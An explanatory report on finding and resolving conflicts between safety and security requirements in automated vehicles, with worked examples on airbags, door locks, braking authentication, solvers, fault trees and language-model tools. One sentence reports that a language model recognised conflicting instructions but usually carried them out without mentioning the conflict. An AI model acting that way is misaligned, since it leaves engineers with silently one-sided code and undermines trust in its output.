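Guide words are short prompts that help engineers think of ways a function can go wrong. Dürrwang and colleagues proposed ten that both safety and security teams can understand, including "trigger", "stopping", "delay" and "manipulation". Nigam and colleagues use guide words to decide what to check again after a change. When engineers add a measure to keep an attacker from triggering a function, they must check whether it could also stop the function when people need it.

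Nigam and colleagues give the example of an airbag, which can cause harm by deploying without a crash or by failing to deploy in one. To prevent unwanted deployment, the safety design requires a crash detector and a gyroscope to agree. They point out that an attacker can exploit this voting mechanism in two ways, by forging the signals to trigger the airbag or by stopping the vote to disable it.

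More generally, suppose a function needs M of N signals to agree. An attacker has to forge M signals to trigger it or block N − M + 1 to stop it. For an airbag that needs two out of two signals, that means forging both or blocking one. Because the two numbers always add up to N + 1, requiring one more of the existing signals to agree makes the function harder to trigger but easier to disable.

The security engineers then discover that an attacker could fire the airbag through the diagnostic port, as with the controller described earlier. They add a plausibility check, which might allow the charges to fire only if the seats are empty. Under the rule, the safety engineers now have to show that this check can't prevent deployment in a crash, but Nigam and colleagues argue that these engineers don't need to reassess the rest of the airbag's safety.

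Whether the check conflicts with safety depends on where it is in the design. If it applies only to diagnostic commands, it doesn't affect deployment in a crash. But if it controls the final output that fires the charges, it will block the airbag whenever someone is in the seat. A requirement only to "check that firing is plausible" permits both designs, so engineers need to apply the rule again once they have chosen one.

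A dismantler's command is also a legitimate reason to fire the charges. If the scrapped car has a damaged seat sensor that always reports a passenger, the check will stop the dismantler from firing them. Engineers should therefore list every legitimate reason for a function to act before they apply the rule.

The rule also helps engineers avoid neglecting the hazard that seems less serious. Nigam and colleagues rate an airbag's failure to deploy as low impact because the seat belt may still protect the passenger. That assumption is optimistic for a severe crash. An engineer who looked only at high-impact hazards might miss a plausibility check that disables the airbag.

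For the taxi, the rule would find the conflicts over crash signals and false obstacles. It is quick to apply because it starts from one measure and one function. However, it misses side effects on other functions, such as when a check on door messages delays braking. It also does not cover timing, so it would miss an airbag that deploys 100 ms late, which has neither stopped working nor triggered without cause. Engineers could add a similar rule that requires reviewing every new check under the guide word "delay". Nigam and colleagues suggest that their rule could extend to other guide words, but they leave the automatic detection of timing contradictions to future work.

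### Exchanges between the two teams

Safety and security teams can do one combined analysis, or work in parallel and reconcile their results afterwards. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević warn in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses* that the later the teams discover inconsistencies, the more work they have to repeat. But Nigam and colleagues doubt that a single shared model is practical, because specialists in one field can't be expected to produce a deep analysis in the other. Planned exchanges between the teams let each keep its own methods.

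Schwarzl, Marko and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and security co-engineering for highly automated vehicles*, found no officially accepted way to combine the activities of safety and security teams. SAE J3061, an earlier guide to vehicle cybersecurity, called for the teams to communicate, but Cui and colleagues point out that it didn't explain how to integrate their analyses. In Schwarzl and colleagues' framework, the teams carry out hazard analysis (HARA) and threat analysis (TARA) in parallel, then develop their concepts and requirements the same way. After each activity, they examine the results together for gaps and inconsistencies.

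Pereira and colleagues also recommend a joint meeting before either team starts. There the teams agree on the system's boundaries, the losses to prevent and the assumptions they will make. Later they compare constraints, resolve conflicts and record the results in a shared dossier. For the taxi, the exchanges after the opening meeting might look like this:

| When | Safety team hands over | Security team hands over | Conflict they might find |
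|---|---|---|---|
| After HARA and TARA | Hazards, their severity and the situations where they arise | Attacks that could cause them, and assumptions an attacker could break | The taxi loads software only when parked, but an attacker can forge its speed |
| After writing requirements | Safe states and time limits | Commands the taxi must refuse, and when | Rescuers must be able to open doors that respond only to the passenger |
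| After the detailed design | Latency budget, timeouts and reactions to faults | Message lengths, longest computing times and reactions to failed checks | Authentication makes the braking message late |

The first exchange can change the scope of the safety analysis. The University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety* describes PAS 11281, a specification under which security concerns may change the system's boundaries, the list of systems that could affect safety, the people involved, and the validity of design assumptions. For example, a safety team might leave the taxi operator's server out of its HARA because the taxi can brake without it. If the security team shows that an attacker could use the server to stop the whole fleet, the server belongs in the HARA.

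The information the teams exchange matters as much as when they meet. A delay measured on an idle network is too short to use in the latency budget, so the safety team should ask for the longest delay on a busy network and the assumptions behind it.

The teams also need to decide when they have exchanged enough. Nigam and colleagues suggest a numerical aid that divides confidence in a safety argument into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In their example, these start at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the security analysis has a weight w of 2. Its result determines which value grows. The other two are divided by 1 + w, and the remainder goes to the growing value:

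- If there is no security analysis, uncertainty rises to 0.7.
- If the security risk is unacceptable, disbelief rises to about 0.7.
- If the security risk is acceptable, belief rises to 0.9.

The teams repeat their work until the values are acceptable. But the weight is a matter of judgement, and the calculation doesn't detect conflicts. If a plausibility check makes the security risk acceptable but blocks the airbag in a crash, belief in the airbag's safety still rises to 0.9. The safety engineers therefore have to review the new measure before anyone relies on that number. Nigam and colleagues include this review in their process and suggest looking for added delays and new single points of failure.

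Planned exchanges are a good way to expose each team's assumptions. They can also reveal timing conflicts if the teams meet after choosing the hardware, message formats and software. An automotive security handbook from Packt recommends harmonising the requirements again at this stage, once engineers have assigned them to components. But if a supplier moves the MAC calculation from a dedicated circuit to software after the last meeting, the teams may not notice that braking messages now go out late. They should therefore also meet whenever someone makes such a change or alters a message length, a timeout or the reaction to a failed check.

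A conflict can appear even if the design stays the same. *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* describes a home battery system whose Wi-Fi let maintenance engineers connect to its devices. The analysts saw no conflict between this access and the system's security requirements until they learned that attackers could break the Wi-Fi's protection. Similarly, an operator of automated taxis would need to compare its safety and security requirements again if a researcher published a flaw in the remote assistance link.

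## Can software find conflicts in written requirements?

Software can find conflicts between requirements that are written precisely enough, and it can reduce the number of pairs people have to read. Suppose the driverless taxi has 400 safety requirements and 300 security requirements. Comparing each safety requirement with each security requirement means checking 400 × 300 = 120,000 pairs. At one minute per pair, this would take one person more than a year. Comparing the requirements within each team's own list would add another 124,650 pairs.

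### Choosing which pairs to compare

Most of these pairs are unrelated. Nigam and colleagues suggest keeping only pairs that mention the same signal, such as the command to a door lock. If the taxi has 50 signals and each appears in 8 safety and 6 security requirements, 48 pairs share each signal. That leaves 2,400 pairs, or about a week's work. These pairs still need checking, because two requirements can both depend on the taxi's speed without conflicting.

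The filter misses conflicts if the teams use different names for the same signal, for example "BrakeDemand" and "DecelerationRequest". A shared list of signal names prevents this. Requirements that affect each other outside the software are harder to catch. Suppose one requirement keeps the steering motor running until the taxi has stopped, and another cuts the power to any circuit with a compromised control unit. The two have no signal in common, but they can conflict if the steering motor is on that circuit.

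Engineers can also select pairs that mention the same component, which helps find programs that compete for one processor. But this brings back many harmless pairs. If 100 safety and 100 security requirements mention the perception computer, that component alone produces 10,000 pairs.

Another approach is to search for related requirements by their content. The method in *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) retrieves a fixed number of candidates for each requirement, then uses a small language model to label each one as conflicting or neutral. With ten candidates each, the taxi's 700 requirements would give at most 7,000 pairs. If the conflicting requirement isn't among the ten, the model can't label it as conflicting.

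Filtering can also make the next step's reports more accurate, but it may remove some conflicts. Suppose 30 of the 120,000 pairs conflict, and a program recognises 90% of conflicts but also flags 1% of harmless pairs. Without a filter, it finds 27 conflicts and raises about 1,200 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is only 2%. If a filter first reduces the list to 2,400 pairs that include 25 of the conflicts, the program finds 22 or 23 and raises about 24 false alarms. Precision rises to almost 50%, but recall, the share of all conflicts that it finds, falls from 90% to 75%.

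### A fire door in six lines

Nigam and colleagues check the remaining pairs with a solver, a program that searches for cases that satisfy a set of logical rules. Their example is an emergency door in a building:

*If there is a fire, the door shall be unlocked.*

*If nobody has authenticated, the door shall be locked.*

Both requirements control the lock, so the pair passes the filter. The researchers translate it into a short program for a solver called DLV. With simplified names, the program is:

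| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `locked :- not_authenticated.` | The door is locked if nobody has authenticated |
| `unlocked :- fire.` | The door is unlocked if there is a fire |
| `authenticated v not_authenticated.` | Either someone has authenticated or nobody has |
| `fire v no_fire.` | Either there is a fire or there isn't |
| `contradiction :- locked, unlocked.` | It is a contradiction if the door is both locked and unlocked |
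| `:- not contradiction.` | Discard every case without a contradiction |

The two lines with a "v" make the solver try all four combinations of fire and authentication:

- If there is no fire and someone has authenticated, neither requirement applies.
- If there is no fire and nobody has authenticated, the door is locked.
- If there is a fire and someone has authenticated, the door is unlocked.
- If there is a fire and nobody has authenticated, the door is both locked and unlocked.

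The solver discards the first three cases and returns the fourth, which gives engineers a specific situation to consider. This situation is realistic because people fleeing a fire may not stop to authenticate.

Nigam and colleagues propose a revised security requirement:

*If nobody has authenticated and there is no fire, the door shall be locked.*

The first line of the program becomes `locked :- not_authenticated, no_fire.` and the solver no longer finds a contradiction. But anyone who can set off the fire alarm can now open the door, so the absence of a contradiction doesn't prove the revision is good. The taxi's door requirements have the same form, with a crash signal in place of the fire and a booking in place of authentication.

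DLV uses the closed-world assumption, meaning it treats a statement as false unless a rule supports it. People read a railway timetable the same way. If it lists no train at 3:10, they conclude there isn't one.

The assumption matters when there is a fire and someone has authenticated. No rule then requires the door to be locked, so DLV treats "locked" as false. Classical logic has no such default, and the program treats "locked" and "unlocked" as two separate statements, so a classical solver could make both true and report a contradiction that the requirements don't cause.

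Classical logic can find this conflict, so Nigam and colleagues' conclusion that it isn't suitable for the task is too strong. If engineers use a single statement for the lock and specify that there is a fire and nobody has authenticated, a classical solver will find that neither position satisfies both requirements. But they have to check each combination of inputs or write a more complicated query. If they check only whether the door can ever satisfy both requirements, the solver will find that it can, because both can be satisfied whenever there is no fire.

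### Order and delay

The fire-door program can't express the order of events or how long they take. *Contradictions Identification of Safety and Security Requirements for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack on a chemical plant. The safety requirement is to halt the reactor before disconnecting it from the internet, and the security requirement is to disconnect it first. Both require the same two actions, so a program that records only whether each action happens would find no conflict.

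To find such conflicts, software needs a model of how the system changes over time. Sun, Mohan and colleagues proposed a formal framework in 2009 for detecting conflicts between security needs and safety or real-time properties early in the design. They used Maude, a language in which engineers describe a system's possible states and the rules that turn one state into the next. Nigam and colleagues point out that this may reveal conflicts involving delays, but that the model takes much more work to write than the six lines they wrote themselves.

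An extension called Real-Time Maude adds a clock. Ölveczky (2007), in *Real-Time Maude 2.3 Manual*, explains that it can simulate a system and search for states that the system can reach within a time limit. For example, engineers could use it to examine the conflict between message authentication and the taxi's emergency stop. With invented times, a simple model might have three rules:

- A genuine braking message arrives every 10 ms.
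- After restarting, the brake controller rejects all messages for 60 ms while it recovers its freshness counter.
- If the controller accepts no message for 50 ms, it starts an emergency stop.

The engineers then search the first 100 ms after a restart for a state in which the taxi is making an emergency stop even though the perception computer works and nobody is attacking. The search finds one at 50 ms, 10 ms before the controller would have started accepting messages again. If recovering the counter takes only 30 ms, the search finds no such state. The fire-door method couldn't distinguish these two designs, because they differ only in a number, the recovery time.

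The main difficulty is the number of possible states. Ten control units with 20 states each have about 10 trillion combinations, so engineers have to simplify the model and may leave out the detail that causes the delay. A search that covers 100 ms also cannot show what happens later.

Sun, Ding and colleagues also object that the 2009 framework offers no way to derive the requirements, that its notation is hard to read, and that it looks for opposite requirements under the same assumption. Requirements can also conflict under different assumptions, since a fire and a missing authentication can occur together.

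### One contradiction among 35 requirements

The 2023 method therefore also covers requirements with different conditions. Engineers write every requirement in a fixed sentence pattern, such as "For safety response, if [condition], [subject] shall [action]". They then look for contradictions in three steps:

1. They group requirements that have the same subject and object.
2. Within each group, they look for opposite actions or states, incompatible times, or a different order of the same actions.
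3. They decide whether both requirements can apply at once. A requirement without a condition always applies. If both have conditions, the engineers draw a network of events that could happen together and use their judgement.

Sun, Ding and colleagues tried this on a simplified factory with two driverless transport vehicles and a control centre. They considered the risks of vehicle 1 hitting an obstacle and of hackers taking over the vehicle system, and derived 35 requirements from parts of their analysis.

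They describe one contradiction. After a minor collision, vehicle 1 must accept task data from vehicle 2, which helps it avoid the obstacle. But if hackers control vehicle 2, vehicle 1 must refuse this data. Both situations can occur together if the hackers attack the whole system. Both requirements are labelled "safety", so comparing only safety requirements with security requirements would miss this pair, as with the bank's revolving door.

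The list seems to contain more contradictions. Under one security requirement, vehicle 1 must also refuse the data if hackers control vehicle 2, which contradicts the collision requirement in the same way. Under another security requirement with the same condition, vehicle 1 must accept the safety-critical part of the data. The case study therefore illustrates the procedure but doesn't measure how many contradictions it finds. Sun, Ding and colleagues suggest measuring this in future by comparing methods on the same set of requirements.

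The procedure also isn't fully automatic, because analysts still decide whether two verbs, such as "receive" and "refuse", are opposites. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is time-consuming and can miss contradictions.

### Attacks in a fault tree

*Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems* (Fockel, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) starts from diagrams instead of sentences. A modal sequence diagram shows the messages that components exchange and distinguishes those a component waits for from those it must send. The safety engineer marks hazards on a plan of the system, and the security engineer marks threats. Software then generates a fault tree containing both.

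The software works out from each diagram what happens if a message is missing, unexpected or wrong, or if a component crashes. Blocking a connection causes a missing message, and tampering with it causes a wrong or unexpected one. The software then lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults and attacks that lead to a hazard.

The example system drives a car on motorways and must detect when the car is about to leave one. It determines its position in two ways, by GPS and by matching sensor data to a detailed map, and checks that the results agree. The hazard is that the planned path is missing or wrong. The software found that blocking the map data is enough to cause this, but falsified GPS data causes it only if the sensor data is also wrong.

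The GPS result may be incomplete. If the two positions disagree, the diagram doesn't require the component to send anything, and a missing path is part of the hazard. An attacker who falsifies only the GPS data might therefore still cause the hazard. As with the airbag that needs two signals to agree, a check meant to prevent wrong output can block all output. Another diagram may deal with this case, but engineers should confirm that it does.

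Fockel and colleagues tested the method on two versions of this system:

| | Simplified version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Model elements | 377 | 1,025 |
| Components | 9 | 19 |
| Sequence diagrams | 17 | 43 |
| Paths between attacks or faults and hazards | 83 | 171 |
| Minimal cut sets | 6 | 12 |

The software took less than four seconds in total, so engineers could repeat the analysis after each new security measure. Experts in the field judged the results correct and complete. This is encouraging, but both models describe the same system, and reviewing a list is a weaker test than comparing it with conflicts already found independently.

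The method shows how attacks can lead to hazards. It doesn't test whether two requirements contradict each other, although Fockel and colleagues note that other software can check the same diagrams for inconsistencies.

### Asking a language model directly

So far, people have had to turn the requirements into rules, fixed sentence patterns or diagrams. Language models can read ordinary text, so the simplest approach is to give one the whole document and ask it to find conflicts.

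*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) tested this on documents that set out how AI models should behave. Its own method, VeriSpec, first extracts the individual rules and links related ones in a graph. A language model then checks each candidate pair in context, including exceptions and rules about priority, and reports an inconsistency only if no behaviour could satisfy both rules. These are some of the results:

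| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Check the document section by section | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Use the rule graph without the final check | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

Asking directly cost little but found no real inconsistencies. VeriSpec did much better, finding confirmed inconsistencies at a cost of about $11 each, but more than half of its reports were wrong. Precision doesn't show how many inconsistencies it missed, and calculating recall would require a complete list of the real ones.

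*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) measured how well Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, finds quality problems in requirements. Even in the best runs, the model found only half of the problems. Its median accuracy was 74%, but its median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.40 out of 1.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 20 of 100 requirements have a problem, and the model flags 20 requirements but is right about 8 of them. Its precision and recall are both 40%, so its F1 score is 0.40. Its accuracy is still 76%, because it also correctly leaves 68 of the 80 problem-free requirements unflagged. A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 80%.

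Language models can recognise contradictions, but they may not mention them unless asked. *ConInstruct* (2025) planted conflicts in instructions to language models. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, identified conflicts with nearly 100% accuracy if an instruction contained more than two. But when told only to carry out the instructions, it usually didn't mention the conflicts. Engineers who ask a language model to write code from conflicting requirements may therefore get code that satisfies only one of them, without warning.

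*A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) notes that using the passive voice in requirements may make contradictions harder to detect. For example, "Unverified messages shall be discarded" doesn't specify which control unit must discard them, so software can't determine whether the sentence contradicts a requirement for the brake controller.

### Letting a language model translate for a solver

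A language model can also translate the requirements into logic and have a solver search for conflicts. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) did this for requirements about text, such as which characters a string may contain. The system either detects that no string can satisfy all the requirements or produces one that does. It performed almost as well with the model's translations as with correct hand-written checks. The researchers suggest that the approach might extend to safety requirements about the positions and paths of automated vehicles.

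The main risk is a wrong translation. The solver's reasoning may be flawless, but it then applies to a requirement that nobody wrote. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) points out that there is usually no correct translation to compare with. Its system, VERIMED, therefore has the language model translate the same sentence several times and uses a solver to look for a case where the versions disagree. For example, the taxi might have this requirement:

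*The outside handle may open if the passenger has booked or there has been a crash and the taxi has stopped.*

One translation might require the taxi to have stopped before the door opens, whether the passenger has booked or there has been a crash. Another might require this only after a crash. The solver would return the case where the two differ, in which the passenger has booked and the taxi is still moving. Someone then has to rewrite the sentence so that the door can't open at 50 km/h. If every translation contains the same mistake, the solver finds no difference and the mistake goes unnoticed.

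VERIMED also checks whether all the requirements can be met at once, and whether any are redundant or have no effect. *GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic et al., 2025) uses one language model agent to describe a vehicle's hardware and software and another to write the rules that the description must satisfy. A conventional program then checks the description against the rules. This saves work, but if both agents misread the same specification, the description may satisfy the rules even though both are wrong.

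### Are there tests on vehicles?

None of the scores above comes from pairs of safety and security requirements for a vehicle. Researchers have mostly worked on safety and security separately. *SAFARI* (2026) tests language models on real industrial hazard analyses, including the risk ratings and safety goals. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) uses language models to derive safety requirements, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) uses them for threat analysis. If these tools make requirements easier to write, engineers may have more pairs to compare.

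*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) covers both safety and security, and warns that language models can invent signals that don't exist and can't guarantee timing. The filter for shared signals would also fail on an invented signal, because it wouldn't match the real one in the other team's requirement. The paper proposes giving the model a chain of events that records causes, timing and data flow. This could help with conflicts such as late braking messages if the times in the chain are correct.

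### Assumptions that hide or invent conflicts

A solver checks only the rules it receives. DLV finds no contradiction in the revised fire-door requirements, but the program treats "unlocked" as a label with no link to the physical bolt. If the bolt needs power to open and the fire cuts the power, people are trapped even though the lock has received the right command. DLV misses this conflict between the lock and the need to escape because the program doesn't include the power supply.

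A missing fact can also produce a conflict that can't happen. For example, the rule that the taxi's brakes ignore demands while software is loading causes no conflict if the taxi loads software only when parked. A solver without this fact will include loading at 50 km/h and report a contradiction. Engineers can exclude this case with one more line:

`:- moving, loading.`

But an attacker who forges the speed signal could make this case happen, and the line would then hide the conflict. The solver doesn't distinguish assumptions about physical facts from assumptions about things an attacker can change.

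Engineers can label each such line as an assumption and repeat the check without it. If a conflict appears, the security team knows it has to protect that assumption. For 20 assumptions, this takes 20 extra runs. Checking every pair, in case an attacker breaks two assumptions together, takes another 190.

Software can check only the assumptions that someone has written down. In *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020) warn that security arguments often contain implicit assumptions, which can lead to implementation errors. They propose writing the arguments in logic so that engineers can check whether a new security measure breaks a safety assumption, for example by increasing communication delay. That check requires a record of how much delay the safety team assumed.

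The factory example contains a hidden assumption of this kind. Vehicle 1 must refuse data from vehicle 2 if that data indicates that hackers are in control. Hackers are unlikely to let vehicle 2 report this, and vehicle 1 has to read the data before it knows to refuse it. The sentence still fits the pattern, and a solver would simply treat the condition as true or false.

Mistakes in the rules can also cause the solver to miss conflicts. If two assumptions contradict each other, no situation satisfies both, so the solver finds no conflict. Engineers can test for this by first removing the line that discards cases without a contradiction. The fire-door program should then return four cases. If it returns none, the rules have excluded every possible situation.

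## How is a conflict resolved once it has been found?

Engineers can resolve a requirement conflict in five ways, and it makes sense to try them in this order:

1. Narrow the conditions of a requirement so that the two no longer apply at once. For example, the taxi loads software only when parked.
2. Use another mechanism for the same purpose, such as a mechanical door release instead of an electronic one.
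3. Change the architecture, for instance by moving the remote assistance software to its own control unit so that a patch can't affect the brakes.
4. Give one requirement priority when both apply.
5. Accept the remaining risk and add another layer of protection to reduce it.

Narrowing a condition may take only a few lines of software, but adding a wire or control unit is expensive once the design is fixed. Giving one requirement priority over another comes late in the list because the vehicle then deliberately violates one of them.

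Sabaliauskaite and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, in which the teams look for alternative measures, compare them, and make trade-offs only if the remaining risk is acceptable. They also cite a 2020 survey by Kavallieratos and colleagues, which found that 49 of 68 methods for developing safety and security together don't address how to resolve conflicts.

One example is the conflict between installing software updates and keeping taxis in service. A control unit with two memory banks can run the taxi from one bank while it loads the update into the other. The taxi must still be parked when it switches banks, and the new software must still be revalidated.

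Another suggestion, for vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio, is to process safety-critical data immediately and apply more thorough security to the rest. This is less convincing because, although it saves time, it gives the weakest protection to the messages an attacker would most like to forge.

### A braking request that fails authentication

Suppose the taxi is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead. The perception computer requests full braking at 8 m/s², but the message authentication code (MAC) fails because the brake controller has just restarted and lost its session key. Two requirements now conflict:

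*If the perception computer requests emergency braking, the brake controller shall brake at full force.*

*If a braking message fails authentication, the brake controller shall not act on it.*

The failed MAC alone doesn't show whether the request is genuine. But the perception computer sends a braking message every 10 milliseconds. If an attacker merely adds forged requests, the genuine messages continue to arrive with valid MACs. If the controller has lost its key, every message fails. The engineers can therefore narrow the security requirement:

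*If a braking message fails authentication and a valid one has arrived within the last 20 milliseconds, the brake controller shall discard the failed message.*

A passenger with a plug-in device now has to block the genuine messages as well as forge new ones. Discarding a single corrupted message usually does little harm, since the next one arrives after the taxi has travelled 14 cm. But the latency budget for the fast road had only 3.4 ms to spare, so waiting 10 ms for the next message exceeds the budget by 6.6 ms. The safety team has to save that time elsewhere or allow for one lost message.

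Another mechanism can make genuine failures rarer. For example, the controller could save its freshness counter to permanent memory once a second and, after a restart, accept any value higher than the saved one. An attacker could then replay a message sent between the last save and the restart, but only until the next genuine message moves the counter forward. Saving the counter doesn't help if the controller has lost its key.

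The remaining conflict arises when no valid message has arrived for more than 20 ms and the controller receives an unverified request for full braking. After 50 ms without a valid message, the controller starts to brake at 4 m/s² anyway. The engineers have to decide whether it should brake sooner and harder.

### Limited braking, a second channel or an obstacle check

A vehicle could obey unverified requests but limit the braking force. The table uses the same following car as the example of the projected pedestrian. That car is 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s². The figures do not include the time the brakes need to build up force.

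| Response to the unverified request | If genuine, the taxi hits the pedestrian at | If forged, the car behind hits the taxi at |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and wait for the timeout | 32 km/h | no collision |
| Brake at 4 m/s² immediately | 31 km/h | no collision |
| Brake at 6 m/s² immediately | 13 km/h | 19 km/h |
| Brake at 8 m/s² immediately | no collision | 35 km/h |

No level of braking avoids both collisions. The taxi needs to brake at 6.4 m/s² or more to stop before the pedestrian, but the car behind can stop in time only if the taxi brakes at 5.4 m/s² or less. Braking at 6 m/s² looks like a reasonable compromise because a pedestrian is much more vulnerable than car occupants. But it lets an attacker who can block valid messages make the taxi brake harder than it would after a timeout. The controller could be designed to brake harder only when no vehicle is close behind, but it would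 need data from a rear sensor, which the attacker may also be able to forge.

A second channel can remove the need to compromise between safety and security. The perception computer could send emergency braking requests to the brake controller over a dedicated wire as well as the CAN bus. The controller brakes fully if a request on the bus also arrives over the wire, and otherwise discards it. An attacker who has access only to the CAN bus can't forge the signal on the wire.

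The wire creates a new conflict between fail-safe and fail-secure behaviour. If a voltage on the wire means "brake", a loose connector can block a genuine request. If the absence of a voltage means "brake", anyone who cuts the wire can stop the taxi. The wire also doesn't protect against altered software in the perception computer, because that software could use both channels.

With an independent obstacle check, a radar connected directly to the brake controller could confirm that something is in the way, so the controller would not have to rely on the sender. If this takes 50 ms, the taxi travels an extra 70 cm and still stops about 2 metres before the pedestrian. But the radar may miss a real pedestrian, and an attacker may be able to fool it.

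The engineers must also decide what the taxi should do if the radar detects an obstacle while a valid message specifies no braking. If the radar takes precedence, its false alarms will stop a taxi that is working properly. If the message takes precedence, an attacker who controls the perception computer can make the taxi hit someone the radar has detected.

If the hardware design is still open, the dedicated wire is probably the best choice, because it is cheap and doesn't depend on interpreting the scene. The radar costs more but also helps if the perception computer crashes. If neither is possible, the engineers have to choose a braking force and accept some risk.

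### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using overlapping layers of protection so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. Menon and Vidalis point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that both safety and security engineers already work this way, because no system can be completely safe or completely secure. They propose using it to resolve conflicts by prioritising either the safety or the security measure, then adding a layer of the other kind to address the weakness this creates.

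The taxi's engineers could do this in either direction:

- They could put the safety requirement first and brake at 6 m/s² on an unverified request. The extra security layer could be a gateway that keeps the diagnostic port from sending braking messages.
- They could put the security requirement first and discard the request. The extra safety layer could be to slow to 30 km/h when authentication starts failing occasionally. From that speed, even the timeout's gentle braking stops the taxi within about 9 metres.

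Each layer can create another conflict, so the teams have to check each new measure against the existing requirements. For example, the gateway must not block a mechanic's brake test, and an attacker who causes occasional authentication failures could slow the whole fleet.

Two layers give much less protection if one flaw can defeat both. This can happen if the gateway and the brake controller use the same cryptographic software, as with the two braking channels that run the same software.

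Menon and Vidalis argue that developers can accept some hazards and weaknesses this way without significantly compromising safety or security. This is plausible, but they leave a case study to future work and give no rule for deciding whether to put safety or security first.

Safety and security teams may disagree about how much remaining risk is acceptable. Menon and Vidalis explain that British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), while security rules require "appropriate and proportionate" measures and leave more to the organisation's own appetite for risk. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving transport, considered applying ALARP to vehicle cybersecurity. Manufacturers would adopt every measure unless the time, money and effort it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Vehicle approval rules may not require this, but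 Zenzic expected it to meet or exceed them and to make engineering decisions easier to defend.

Suppose the dedicated wire costs €40 per taxi, or €100,000 for a fleet of 2,500. Over the fleet's life, it is expected to prevent 0.02 deaths, which the company values at €3 million each, for a benefit of €60,000. The wire would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company would probably still have to install it, because a cost 1.7 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

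### Should safety always come first?

One simple rule is that safety always takes priority, because an insurer can replace a stolen taxi but nobody can undo a death. Engineers can apply this rule without estimating how often attackers will strike. It works well when the security requirement protects only money or data. For instance, if rescuers need to know how many passengers are in a crashed taxi, privacy shouldn't prevent the operator from telling them.

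Even then, the rule needs a limit. A tiny safety benefit wouldn't justify publishing every passenger's trips.

The main objection is that an insecure safety function can itself cause harm. Menon and Vidalis quote a slogan from Bloomfield and colleagues, "if it's not secure, it's not safe." An attacker can disable a backup, or use a non-critical program to disrupt a critical one. The airbag controller that accepted the textbook key had a firing function to protect dismantlers, but an attacker could use the same function to injure a driver at a red light.

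In the braking example, both requirements protect people. Applying the rule according to which team wrote each requirement would mean obeying the unverified request, even if forged requests were far more common than genuine ones with failed MACs. It is better to compare the expected injuries and give safety priority over losses of money, data or service. But comparing injuries requires an estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

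### Combining faults and attacks in one tree

A combined fault and attack tree can help engineers estimate which response to a failed MAC is safer. The event at the top is a collision caused by the brake controller's response, which can happen in two ways:

- A real emergency occurs while the controller has no session key, and the controller discards the request.
- An attacker blocks the valid messages and forges a request, and the controller obeys it.

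Suppose each taxi loses its session key once in 1,000 hours of driving and takes two seconds to get a new one. It also makes one emergency braking request every 100 hours. The fleet of 2,500 taxis drives 13.7 million hours a year, so it makes about 137,000 such requests. If the events are independent, the expected number of requests without a key is

137,000 × 2 / 3,600,000 = 0.076 a year

or one in 13 years. Suppose hitting the pedestrian is five times as harmful as being hit from behind. Even if every discarded request led to a collision, obeying unverified requests would be better only if attackers succeeded fewer than 0.38 times a year across the whole fleet.

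Faulty MACs and emergencies may not be independent. Crowded junctions have more pedestrians stepping into the road, and they also put more load on the perception computer, which might cause faulty MACs. If one emergency request in 10,000 failed for this reason, there would be about 14 such failures a year. Obeying requests with faulty MACs would then be better unless attackers succeeded more than 68 times a year. The best choice therefore depends on the attack rate and on how strongly the faults and emergencies are linked.

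An ordinary tree also ignores the order of events. Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMP), which Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou used to model safety and security together, add that order to the tree. Each basic event has its own random process, and a trigger can start one process when another event happens. For example, an attacker can start trying to block messages only after connecting a device to the taxi.

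Suppose a passenger needs an average of 5 minutes to connect the device and then 30 minutes to get the attack working. If both times are exponentially distributed, the chance of finishing during a 20-minute ride is 39%. A tree that treated the steps as independent and starting at the same time would give 48%. If the attack step instead takes an average of 5 hours, the chance falls to 5%. A wrong estimate of the attack time can therefore matter much more than the choice between an ordinary tree and BDMP.

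Even a good estimate of the likelihood of an attack goes out of date as weaknesses and patches become public. Menon and Vidalis add that this likelihood depends on the attack's consequences, because attackers may try harder if they can gain more. A design that brakes hard on unverified requests may therefore attract attacks that don't appear in past data.

### A model of linked failures

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, studied what happens when faults and attacks aren't independent. They used a copula, a function that combines two separate probabilities into the probability that both events happen:

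P(both by time t) = C(F_safety(t), F_security(t))

If the events are independent, C multiplies the two probabilities. If they are as closely linked as possible, C gives the smaller of the two. Other copulas lie between these cases or describe events that tend to exclude each other.

In one of their examples, a driver-assistance unit has a 0.18% chance of a hardware failure within 200 hours and a 44% chance of a successful attack. The chance of both depends strongly on the assumed correlation:

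| Assumed correlation | Chance of both failures within 200 hours |
|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.0004% |
| 0 | 0.080% |
| 0.65 | 0.181% |

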